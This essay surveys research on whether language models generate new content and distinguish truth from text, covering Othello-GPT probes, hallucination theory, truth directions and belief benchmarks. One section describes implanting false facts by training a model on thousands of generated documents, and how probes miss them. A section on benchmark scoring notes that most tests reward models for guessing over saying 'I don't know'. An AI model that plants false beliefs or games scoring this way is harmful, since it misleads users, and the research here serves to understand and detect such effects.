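A small artificial corpus makes it easier to tell whether a model has added something. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. To know which moves are legal, you have to know the colour of every disc, and each disc's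 colour can change many times during a game.

Othello-GPT was trained to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was just a list of squares, and nothing in the text described the board, the colours or the rules. The model's top choice was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. It hadn't just memorized games, because when the researchers left out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, a new model trained on the rest still chose illegal moves only 0.02% of the time in games with that opening.

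The researchers then trained probes to predict from the numbers inside the network whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probes got 1.7% of the squares wrong, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. But these probes were fairly powerful, and simpler ones got at least 20% wrong, so the powerful probes might have been computing the board themselves rather than reading it from the network. In 2023, however, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that simple probes work very well if they are trained to identify "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, so it is convenient to represent the board from the point of view of whoever moves next.

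Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that the model must also use the information that a probe finds. Li and colleagues tested this by changing the numbers inside the network until the probe reported one disc as having a different colour. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The model got an average of 2.68 moves wrong without the change and 0.12 with it, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal ones it missed. This also worked for boards that no legal game could produce, and the corpus can't have contained games leading to those.

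The claim that models add no content is therefore false of Othello-GPT, unless "content" includes everything someone could infer from the text. The lists of moves determine the board, so the corpus did contain that information implicitly. But the model had to compute the board from the moves, and it did so correctly for games that were not in its training data.

### Manhattan with impossible streets

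Good predictions can also come from combining many narrow rules. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) examined individual units of the network and found many that each apply one such rule, for example about what happens to a disc when a player moves next to it and certain other squares are occupied. On this account, Othello-GPT gets the board right by adding these rules together.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether models treat situations consistently. A model that tracks the board should allow the same continuations after two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and should distinguish between lists that lead to different boards. The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games did well on these tests, but a version trained on tournament games did badly, even though it nearly always made legal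 moves.

They also trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models could give directions between two points almost perfectly. But when the researchers reconstructed the map that these directions implied, it contained streets that don't exist, some running over other streets at impossible angles. The problem showed when the models were forced to take occasional detours. With detours at only 1% of turns, a model trained on shortest routes reached its destination about two-thirds of the time. A model trained on random routes did much better, presumably because its training data included more unusual places.

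In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked what models carry over to a new task. A transformer trained on the orbits of planets predicted their positions very accurately. After further training to predict the forces on the planets, its predictions fitted no sensible law, and the wrong law they implied changed from one set of solar systems to another. In Othello, models tended to confuse different boards that had the same legal next moves.

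These results count against the assumption that accurate predictions show a model has understood the system behind the text, but they don't support the claim that models only repeat their training text. A narrow rule about neighbouring discs still applies to games that nobody has played, and a model with a wrong map of Manhattan still gave correct directions for journeys that weren't in its training text. The models had generalised, but often in ways that failed in unusual situations.

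### Two open problems out of 68

Open mathematical problems offer another test, because the training text should not contain their solutions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved 2 of 68 such problems. If both solutions are correct and new, they are enough to refute the claim that models never add content.

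Checking that a solution is new can be difficult. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website listing Erdős's problems, replied that he had marked these ten as open because he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in the existing literature, which was useful but closer to a library search than a discovery.

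Two successes out of 68 are also a poor measure of how often the model can do this. Some problems remain open because they are extremely hard, and others because few people have tried them. The 66 failures aren't evidence that the model only repeats its training text, since mathematicians hadn't solved those problems either.

The corpus alone probably doesn't explain the two successes. When developers reward a model for correct answers, the checking program supplies information that may not be anywhere in the text. Each verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit, but training can involve a great many. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with rewards to their base models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the base models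 solved more with hundreds of attempts. This suggests that the rewards mostly made the models better at finding solutions that the base models could already reach occasionally. The researchers tested much smaller models than GPT-6 Astra, and more reward training might have a different effect.

Computation also matters. A model that writes out a long chain of reasoning can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. If it makes a million attempts and a program picks out the one correct proof, the choice supplies about 20 bits of information. A defender of the parrot comparison could say that the search made the discovery and the language model only supplied the material. This is partly fair when a separate program does the choosing, but less convincing for reward training, which changes the model's weights so that it can then solve other problems without the checker. Without access to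 the training and the failed attempts, outsiders can't tell how much each source contributed to GPT-6 Astra's solutions.

### From "trained to predict" to "only repeats"

A common argument for the parrot view is that developers train a language model to predict the next token, so predicting tokens is all it does, and it can therefore only repeat patterns from its text. Millière and Buckner call a close relative of this argument the "redescription fallacy". They identify two mistakes in it. It leaves out later training, which rewards things other than predicting the corpus, and it treats the goal of training as a complete description of the trained system.

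The second mistake would matter even without later training. The loss depends only on a model's output probabilities, so two models that reach the same probabilities in different ways have the same loss. A small network can get every training example of modular division right by memorizing the answers or by learning how to divide. It predicts the next token either way, as do Infini-gram, which looks text up, and Othello-GPT, which predicts moves by keeping track of a board.

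It is also questionable to infer that a model only repeats text because it was trained to predict text. Developers typically go through most of a corpus only once or a few times. When the model first processes a passage, it hasn't yet memorized it, so a model that could only repeat earlier passages would have a high loss wherever the text was new. Training therefore reinforces anything that helps predict unfamiliar text, including memorizing common phrases and learning how discs turn over in Othello.

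But if the argument from next-token prediction fails, that doesn't show that a model can reason or has a good map of Manhattan, because the training objective doesn't settle either question.

### Are brains only neurons firing?

People who reject the reductive argument often reply that brains are only neurons firing, yet people know things, so it proves nothing to say that a language model is only predicting tokens. They are right to object to the word "only", because a correct description of a system's small parts doesn't rule out a correct description of what the whole system does. When somebody adds two numbers, for example, the firing of their neurons is how they add.

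The two descriptions are of different kinds, though. "Neurons firing" describes what a brain is made of and how its parts behave. The equivalent for a language model would be "numbers being multiplied and added". "Predicting the next token" describes what developers trained the system to do. A closer parallel would be evolution, which favoured brains that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. People with those brains can still do things other than reproduce, such as prove theorems.

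The parallel with brains also gives no positive reason to think that a model knows anything. Livers consist of cells too, but they don't have knowledge, and our evidence that people know things doesn't depend on facts about neurons. The parallel also doesn't refute every explanation that begins with "only". If engineers opened a chatbot and found Ned Block's machine, which looks up a recorded reply to everything, pointing out that brains are only neurons wouldn't defend it, because the objection would be to that particular mechanism. Experiments such as those on Othello-GPT matter more than the analogy because they examine the mechanism inside a model.

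Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made a bolder comparison when he tweeted "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u". Bender responds in WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us* that people do reuse phrases they have heard, but because the phrases mean something to them and they want to communicate. If she is right, people differ from models in an important way, because they use words with meaning and intention. That difference doesn't settle whether models can produce something new.

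### Could it all be recombination?

The critics' best reply is that a corpus of trillions of tokens contains so many arguments, examples and half-finished ideas that a system could produce impressive work by combining them, and no reader could recognise all the parts. Nobody can rule this out by inspecting the corpus, and outsiders don't have access to the corpus for most commercial models.

Searching for exact matches can miss copies that have been slightly changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code whose variables and functions had been renamed. The tool did well with pieces of 7 tokens, but with pieces of more than 15 tokens it was far worse at finding the source than the comparison method. Every new name breaks a match, leaving only short fragments that appear in many programs. By the standard of Merrill and colleagues,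 such code might look largely new even if a model had copied every step.

Millière and Buckner describe a more careful version of the sceptical view. On this view, models do produce new text, but they succeed mainly on cases similar to their training examples and fail on cases that are really different. The failures in Manhattan fit this view, as do the failures that small changes to the wording of a task can cause.

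Researchers can test this claim by leaving certain kinds of sentence out of the training text. In one experiment that Millière and Buckner cite, models trained only on sentences with the subject right next to the verb still made the two agree when many words separated them. That is hard to explain as joining up pieces of the training text. Experiments with artificial languages gave mixed results. Transformers were nearly perfect at putting familiar words into familiar kinds of sentence, but failed almost completely at building kinds that weren't in the training text, such as ones with more deeply nested phrases. Later researchers traced part of this failure to quirks in how the tests were written, and the models did considerably better once those were removed.

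Controlled experiments of this kind use small models and simple languages, so they can't show that any particular answer from a commercial assistant is original. But they do show that training on text can produce models that do more than recombine passages, which is enough to reject the claim that no language model can.

Anyone who says that language models only recombine their training text also needs to specify the size of the pieces. If the pieces can be single words, everyone who writes in English only recombines, and so does a mathematician who proves a theorem with familiar symbols and steps. The claim is accurate for the software licences that Pythia copied, even with pieces of 64 tokens, but it is false for 93% of what Pythia wrote when the pieces are ten tokens long.

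## Can a model tell what is true from what is merely written?

A model that can write sentences absent from its training text can also write false ones, and many sentences in that text are false. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting errors and fiction as well as facts, so to know facts, a model would need a way to distinguish true statements from statements that merely occur in text.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that language models have nothing of the kind. They describe generating text as a random walk from token to token, with "no internal symmetry break between truthful and false continuations". This is right about the last step, because software draws true and false tokens from the same probabilities in the same way. But the network has to compute those probabilities first, and it might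 process true and false statements differently along the way. Training could favour this. Encyclopedias, textbooks and news reports mostly agree because they describe the same world, so keeping track of what is true should help to predict them. (For a novel, it should help to keep track of what is true in the story.)

### What calibration measures

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she predicts a 70% chance of rain. The same idea applies to a language model's answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 50 of its answers a probability of 70%, and 35 of those are right, which is exactly 70%. It gives the other 50 a probability of 90%, but only 40 of those are right, which is 80%. A common measure, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps:

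$$\frac{50}{100}\,|0.70 - 0.70| + \frac{50}{100}\,|0.90 - 0.80| = 0.05$$

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) uses the case of 35 right answers out of 50 to show that a well-calibrated model can still mislead people. If the model words all 50 answers as "The answer is X", readers can't tell that 15 are wrong.

Calibration is also different from the ability to tell true statements from false ones. Researchers often measure that ability with the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

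In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues gave models a question and a proposed answer, and scored the answer by the model's probability for the word "true". In larger models, this score separated correct answers from incorrect ones. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to newer open models. For simple statements about things like cities and animals, the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUC of at least 0.96.

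Later training can damage calibration. In a comparison OpenAI published in 2023, the base GPT-4 model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and the version after reinforcement learning was less so. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* why this is to be expected. Pretraining would scale a group of the base model's probabilities up or down if that lowered its loss, but later training rewards other things. The GPT-4 comparison is weak evidence about current assistants, though, because it is three years old and developers have changed their training methods a great deal since.

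### Why base models invent birthdays

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Researchers call plausible false statements like these hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that base models would produce them even if their training text contained no errors.

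Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can get one right only if the corpus states it or the model makes a lucky guess. To estimate how often a model will write about people whose birthdays are missing from the corpus, the argument uses a method that Alan Turing devised. In this method, the share of observations that are the only one of their kind so far is an estimate of the chance that the next one will be of a new kind. If a birdwatcher has noted 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird will be of a new species is about one in five.

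Now suppose a corpus contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. In more text of the same kind, about 20% of the birthday statements would be about people missing from the corpus. A base model that imitates this text will write about such people just as often, and each time it has only a 1 in 365 chance of picking the right date. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%, the error rate satisfies

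$$\text{err} \ge s - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $s$ is the share of statements that appear once (0.20), $N$ is the number of statements ($10^8$), and 364 is the number of wrong dates for each person. The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration by comparing how often the model's output and the corpus contain answers that the model rates above a certain probability. The error rate is at least $0.18 - \delta$, so a well-calibrated base model would get at least about 18% of birthdays wrong.

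The birthdays that appear once aren't necessarily the ones the model gets wrong, since they only indicate how many others are missing. In practice a model will probably get many of them wrong as well, because Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed many exposures to store a fact. Errors in the corpus would add to the total. (An earlier version of the argument, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), left out prompts and the option of answering "I don't know".)

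Kalai and colleagues don't conclude that hallucination is inevitable. A program could answer questions from a database, say "I don't know" to all others, and never hallucinate. But it would imitate the corpus poorly, because people who write about a birthday usually give a date. A base model can correctly assign a probability of 1/365 to each date for a stranger's birthday and still produce a false statement, because the software picks one date at random and prints it.

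### Why later training doesn't stop the guessing

Developers could train a model to say that it doesn't know, but most tests don't reward that. Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 questions. Model A says "I don't know" to the other 40, while Model B guesses and gets 10 right. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, A scores 60 and B scores 70. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine used this scoring.

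They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 75% confident, and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer, where $t$ is the required confidence. For 75%, the formula gives a penalty of 3 points, although the paper lists it as 2. With a 3-point penalty, Model A would still score 60, while Model B would lose 90 points for its 30 wrong guesses and end up at −20.

This shows a developer who wants high scores has a reason to encourage guessing. It doesn't show how many of today's errors come from that incentive, which can't be the only cause. For instance, DeepSeek-V3 also miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 counted them correctly by spelling the word out. The right answer was in the prompt, so this error wasn't due to a missing fact.

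### Is there a direction for truth?

A model's output may hide a distinction that exists inside it, as the work on hidden knowledge suggests. Researchers have therefore trained probes on the vectors that a network computes for true and false statements. A linear probe multiplies the vector $h$ at the end of a statement by a list of weights $w$ and turns the result into a probability:

$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot h}}$$

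If this works, $w$ is called a truth direction, because moving along it leads from false statements to true ones. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that such directions exist and that a probe trained on one set of statements also works on others, including negated ones.

A probe might instead have found something that usually accompanies truth, such as two words often appearing together. Negation is a good test, since "The city of Paris is not in France" contains a familiar pair of words but is false. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed that an earlier set of nonlinear probes failed on negated versions of the statements they had been trained on.

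The layer probed may explain much of this disagreement. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) probed all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 onward. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUC on negated sentences was close to 0, which means they consistently scored false sentences higher than true ones. They may have been detecting that Paris and France belong together. In the middle layers, probes trained on sentences without negation also worked on negated ones, so by then the network seems to have taken the "not" into account.

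The signal is less reliable when the model has to work something out. A usable direction appeared only in later layers for arithmetic and for statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". Probes trained on simple facts did not transfer well to these harder cases.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) retested Marks and Tegmark's claim by measuring how well a classifier could do from the wording alone. On most of their sets of statements it did little better than chance, so the probes must have used more than the wording. But a probe trained on one set can do poorly on another. Probes trained on "larger than" statements about numbers got only 7% of "smaller than" statements right in a model with 13 billion weights, and 55% in one with 70 billion. The 7% is worse than guessing, which suggests that the probe was tracking whether the larger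 number came first rather than whether the statement was true.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that only some models have a consistent truth direction, depending on how capable they are. Even so, the results for simple facts are hard to reconcile with Quattrociocchi and colleagues' claim if it is meant to cover everything inside the network.

### Rewording and fiction

If the signal that probes pick up were about truth, it should survive a change of wording. Haller and colleagues added typos to statements, translated them into French and Spanish, and rearranged them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*. The probes separated true from false less well as the statements became less like ordinary text, measured by the probability the model assigned to them. This happened in every family of models they tested. They retrained the probes on the altered statements, so the decline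 can't be explained by the probes having learned only the original wording. The separation also got worse on questions that the model answered correctly in their normal form.

A typo can make a statement harder for people to read too, and machine translation may introduce mistakes, so some loss is unsurprising. Paraphrases in ordinary English would be a fairer test. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tested an "honesty direction" on paraphrases, and the AUC fell from almost 1 to between 0.52 and 0.59. But the paper used models trained to answer questions wrongly, so the direction may reflect that training rather than any signal from pretraining.

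A probe that can only answer "true" or "false" can't properly classify statements about fiction, such as "Frodo Baggins returned to the Shire", which is true only in Tolkien's story. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore adds a third label, "neither", and reports that common linear probes don't find reliable directions. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) applies this third label both to statements about invented things that can't be in any corpus and to statements about well-known fiction, such as the meanings of Dothraki words. Comparing the two kinds of statement can help show whether a model treats a claim as true merely because it is familiar.

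Poulis and colleagues describe two other relevant results. Stefan Schouten and colleagues found in 2025 that adding a premise before a statement can change whether a probe classifies the statement as true, and Zhuofan Ying and colleagues found in 2026 that truth in fiction is a limit on how far probes generalise. A signal for "true given the text so far", which is different from a signal for what is true in the world, would fit the finding about premises. It would also help predict text, since what follows in a novel depends on what is true in the novel.

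### Training a model that cakes bake at 450°F

Most true statements also appear often in text, so it is hard to tell whether a model responds to a statement's truth or to how often it is written. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by making false statements appear often. The researchers invented 24 false facts, including one that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each one, a language model wrote 40,000 documents that took it for granted, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages, and tested how deeply the model held the false fact.

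First they gave it tasks that depended on the fact without mentioning it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The trained model generally used the false temperature. They then told it that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense, but this made little difference. In a four-turn debate, another model pointed out contradictions, and the trained model often argued back with details from the invented documents. In a similar experiment with a reasoning model, longer reasoning didn't reliably help it find the mistake.

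Models learned some falsehoods less firmly. A model trained to treat gravity as an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified the error when the researchers asked it to criticise a text stating the law. In general, the more a claim conflicted with basic knowledge, the more easily the model abandoned it.

Telling the model the false fact in a prompt had a shallower effect, in that the model used the fact in its tasks but often dropped it when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that even models trained to adopt facts from their prompts hold to them less firmly under challenge than models trained on documents.

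Standard truth probes generally classified the false claims as true and the correct ones as false, except for the most blatant falsehoods. A prompt was enough to produce this result, which is another reason to doubt that these probes measure a settled view about the world. Slocum and colleagues therefore trained stricter probes to find any direction that separated the implanted falsehoods from true statements. These probes caught most of the falsehoods, but they missed all the invented events from after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five from before. (When a probe did catch a falsehood, it may have been reacting to some quirk of the generated documents, so this isn't proof that the model "really knew" better.)

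### What grounds does a model have for what it asserts?

Slocum and colleagues also rewrote the documents to see what made them effective. Replacing invented experts and institutions with real, well-known ones made no difference, and neither did removing them. Documents worked better when they stated the false fact directly and agreed with each other. Variety among the documents had little effect on the model's answers to direct questions but helped it apply the fact elsewhere.

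If pretraining works similarly, a model's grounds for stating that cakes bake at 350°F are that many texts say so and are consistent with each other. This is a good basis where the texts are mostly right, and under reliabilism it might even be enough for knowledge. But the model would have stated 450°F just as firmly if the texts had agreed on that instead. A model does have a partial safeguard, because claims that clash with a great deal of other text, such as the inverse cube law, are harder to implant. This doesn't protect it from errors that fit everything else in the corpus.

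Models may learn which sources to rely on when the corpus gives them a reason to. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, a marker in front of the useful text greatly increased how much of it the models stored. Slocum and colleagues' experiment doesn't rule this out, because all the new documents supported the same claim, so the model never had to choose between a trustworthy and an untrustworthy source on a new question.

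People also learn most facts from what others say, and few bakers have compared cakes at both temperatures. But a baker who becomes suspicious can consult a source she has reason to trust, while a model without search tools can draw only on its weights and the prompt. Further reasoning with the same weights did little to correct the implanted errors.

### "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?"

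Distinguishing what is true from what someone says or thinks also matters in conversation. If a user writes "I believe that X" and then asks "Do I believe that X?", the answer is yes whether or not X is true. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, included such questions in KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions, and later extended their study to 24 models. According to Nature Asia's press release about the extended study, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released from May 2024 onwards were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one, compared with 38.6% for older models.

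The models did much better with other people's beliefs. When the question was about what "Mary believes", newer models lost only 1.6% in accuracy if the belief was false, while older ones lost 15.5%. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) used stories to test whether models could work out what one character thinks another wrongly believes. Base models failed at every size tested, up to 32 billion weights, but frontier models answered every question correctly. So the trouble with "I believe" can't be a general inability to represent false beliefs.

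Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, checked whether newer models still fail. They tested ten open models, including several from Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 family, on 500 true and 500 false claims. With "I believe", accuracy was still 28 percentage points lower for false claims than for true ones. The gap was 50 points with "I vaguely remember", but with "I seriously doubt" accuracy was higher for false claims. They did not test closed commercial models, which may behave differently.

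They suspected that the models were answering whether X is true instead of whether the user believes it. To test this, they added an instruction that either required or forbade checking the claim. The table gives the average accuracy on false claims:

| User's words | No instruction | Must check the claim | Must not check the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I believe" and similar | 48.3% | 37.2% | 80.7% |
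| "I vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 62.0% |
| "I am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 81.5% |
| "I seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 80.6% |

Adding one sentence removes much of the problem, so the models can usually report a user's false belief but often answer a different question. This is a real fault in an assistant that takes notes for a doctor or a lawyer, but it is weak evidence that models can't tell truth from belief. A model that couldn't tell true claims from false ones would have no basis for treating them so differently.

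## Must a knower be an agent in contact with the world?

Some philosophers would deny that a model knew anything even if researchers found a signal inside it that perfectly separated true statements from false ones. They think a knower has to be able to check claims against the world, or act in it, or at least use words that are about something, and that training on text gives a model none of these abilities.

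### Alice asks Bob and a chatbot

Shanahan imagines that Alice asks Bob which country lies south of Rwanda, and Bob says he thinks it's Burundi. Bob is often wrong about such things, so she also asks BOT, a simple chatbot built on a language model, and gets the same answer. Alice might say that both knew. Shanahan doubts that "knew" means the same thing in the two cases.

Bob understands that a person is asking and answers in order to tell her something. He can also find out whether he is right by looking it up, asking somebody or going there. BOT can do none of this. Its software puts a hidden script before Alice's question. The script is a dialogue between a user and "a clever and knowledgeable AI agent", and the model predicts how it continues.

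Shanahan calls it a category mistake to treat a language model's knowledge of which words probably come next as knowledge of where Burundi is. He sees no such mistake in attributing beliefs to the chatbot, which he calls BOT, because a whole system could in principle have them. But he thinks BOT has none, since a system has beliefs about the world only if it can revise them in the light of evidence from the world. He is asking whether we would still want to say BOT "knows" things once we understood how it works, and doesn't claim that a hidden fact settles what it "really" knows.

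The argument about the model proves less than it seems to, because a system could know both that a word is likely and the separate fact behind it, and could use the fact to predict the word. Claude 3.5 Haiku went through an intermediate step about Texas to get from Dallas to Austin. An encyclopedia does nothing like that, so Shanahan's comparison with one leaves out something that models do.

The argument about checking is harder to answer. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model on documents about baking cakes at 450°F, it kept defending that temperature when challenged. Unlike Bob, the model could not test the temperature by baking a cake.

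### A kind of knowledge for models

The cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul agree that models lack something people have, but in *From task structures to world models* (2023) they still credit models with "instrumental knowledge", which consists of abilities such as using language and performing particular tasks. They suggest this may be a new kind of knowledge and contrast it with the "worldly" knowledge of ordinary people.

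The idea of a world model, a structured representation of the things and processes that a text describes, connects instrumental and worldly knowledge. The more a language model's abilities draw on such representations, the closer its instrumental knowledge comes to worldly knowledge. Yildirim and Paul also point out that world models are demanding to use, so a network may compromise between using them and just getting common tasks done. That would fit the transformer that gave good taxi directions in Manhattan even though the map they implied contained impossible streets.

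Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026) begin from a similar view in *The Epistemological AI Turn*. They hold that models lack belief, justification and the ability to evaluate truth, and so can't have justified true belief. They then ask whether some other form of knowledge might apply to models. In 2026 Paul herself proposed versions of truth, belief and justification adapted to instrumental knowledge, and accepted that a model would not have such knowledge if its answers were unreliable.

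People often extend words in this way without confusion. Engineers talk about a computer's memory, and nobody infers that the computer remembers events as a person does. Extending "know" to models arguably changes the question, since someone who asks whether a model knows where Burundi is, in the ordinary sense, isn't helped much by an answer that uses a different sense. It causes confusion when people treat a claim made in the new sense as if it were made in the old one, for example by trusting a model that "knows medicine" as they would trust a doctor.

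The cake experiment can test whether a redefinition has gone too far. The model trained on the false documents predicts text about 450°F ovens well and uses the figure consistently in its tasks. If such success were enough to make an answer "true", the model would know that cakes bake at 450°F, and the account would no longer be about knowledge of facts. If the answer must also be right about cakes, the ordinary notion of truth still applies, and the disagreement is only about belief and justification.

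Paul's condition on reliability helps here only if it means reliability about the world, because a model could reliably reproduce the errors in its corpus. For knowledge of wording or content, though, an account based on abilities seems about right. If a model can reword a statement, reverse it and draw conclusions from it, it's hard to see what more we could ask before agreeing that it has the content. The remaining doubt comes from people who think a model's words have no content at all.

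### Does a map know the way home?

Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything* (2024), deny that language models have even instrumental knowledge. They compare the models to maps and abacuses. It takes knowledge to make or use a map, but the map doesn't know the way home. They argue that a map can be neither ignorant nor informed, because it is a tool and has no destination to reach. Models likewise, they argue, perform our tasks and have none of their own, and people, not the models, judge whether the answers are true or relevant.

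Whether this begs the question depends on what calling something a "tool" rules out. A guide dog serves its owner's purposes, and its trainers shaped its behaviour for the job, but it may well know the way home. So a thing can be useful to somebody else, or even produced for that use, and still know something. Goddu and her co-authors could answer that the dog also has needs and does things for its own sake. That is a real difference, but the argument then rests on agency, and the comparison with maps adds nothing.

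The claim that models aren't agents rests mostly on another paper and on the observation that developers designed ChatGPT to seem like somebody. But designing a system to appear to have an ability can also give it that ability. Engineers who set out to imitate a person doing sums, for example, may build a machine that really adds.

They also argue that a model of something never becomes the thing it models. This is true of storms, since a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, but not of addition, since a simulation of somebody adding 17 and 25 has to reach 42 and in doing so adds the numbers itself. The argument therefore works only if knowing is more like a storm than like addition in this respect, which is what the two sides disagree about.

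A map is also a very simple thing to compare a model with. A satnav contains a map, but it also tracks where the car is, works out a route and finds another one when the driver misses a turning. Most people would hesitate to say that it knows the way, but it does more than a paper map. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) call such a system an "agentic tool", meaning that it pursues specified goals with some autonomy while people still set its objectives and the conditions of its use. The term doesn't imply human-like intentions. If the category makes sense, something can be a tool and still act, so calling a model a tool doesn't settle whether it knows anything.

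### Lights on a wall

Goddu and her co-authors' second argument doesn't depend on the word "tool". Someone who watches coloured lights on a wall turn green, yellow and red repeatedly can soon predict the next colour, but may have no idea that a traffic light outside is producing the pattern, or that switching it off would end it. They conclude that no amount of prediction can give anyone the notion of making something happen, which people develop from early childhood through their own and other people's actions.

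The distinction is sound, and it has a standard mathematical form. Suppose storms occur on 10% of days but on 70% of days when a barometer reads low. Then

$$P(\text{storm} \mid \text{low reading}) = 0.7, \qquad P(\text{storm} \mid do(\text{low reading})) = 0.1$$

A logbook of barometer readings and storms is enough to work out $P(\text{storm} \mid \text{low reading})$, the probability of a storm when the barometer reads low. It isn't enough to work out $P(\text{storm} \mid do(\text{low reading}))$, the probability of a storm when somebody forces the needle down. Forcing the needle down has no effect on the weather, but the same entries would fit a world in which barometers cause storms.

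Unlike the lights in the traffic-light example, a corpus includes people's reports of what they did and what happened next, and textbooks that explain why tapping a barometer won't bring rain. A model that predicts such text well has to continue "the needle fell" differently from "I pushed the needle down". So the traffic-light example shows that predicting bare sequences isn't enough for causal knowledge, but it leaves open whether predicting descriptions of causes could be.

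Goddu and her co-authors might reply that the model would then have only sentences about causation and no grasp of it. Their evidence for this comes from how children learn. It shows how humans acquire the notion of a cause, but not that there is no other way to acquire it.

Later training also weakens their point. They say psychologists normally use "instrumental" for what an animal learns from the results of its own actions, as when a rat learns to press a lever for food. Training with verifiable rewards is similar, because the result of each attempt changes what the model is likely to produce next time. The consequences are narrow in range, and a model rewarded for correct code doesn't want the reward as a rat wants food. But the model is still learning from the results of its own outputs, so the phrase "no amount of prediction" doesn't describe this kind of training.

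*Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023) makes the more moderate claim that language models are a powerful means of passing on what people have already written, but that their training includes nothing that, like perception and causal inference, serves to discover the truth. Some human learning is similar. Children who watch somebody perform a complicated action will copy steps that obviously contribute nothing, and they tend to accept what others tell them until other evidence directly contradicts it. But children can also investigate. The paper's claim is still fair for pretraining, but it doesn't fit training that rewards models for answers that have been checked.

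### The octopus and the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published the best-known argument that text alone can't supply meaning in 2020. In their story, two people on separate desert islands talk through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus that knows nothing of life on the surface taps the cable and learns to predict their replies more and more accurately. Bender and Koller claim that the octopus will never understand the words, however good its predictions become, because it has never encountered the things they refer to.

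Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, argue that a person can know about something without direct contact with it. They draw on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who argues that existing knowledge can serve as evidence for new knowledge just as well as observation can. For example, a physicist can build on a published result without repeating the experiment. People have put an immense amount of knowledge into text, so Gomes and Shyam think a model trained on text can acquire knowledge from it.

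That reply leaves out the step of understanding what is said. The published result is evidence for the physicist because she already understands it. The islanders' knowledge isn't evidence for the octopus until the octopus can work out what they are saying, and Bender and Koller deny that it can.

A stronger reply is that text carries a lot of structure. Othello-GPT inferred the state of a board from lists of moves, so a good enough predictor can recover facts that its text never describes. The octopus might similarly infer that the islanders live on two pieces of land, that coconuts fall and that fires need wood.

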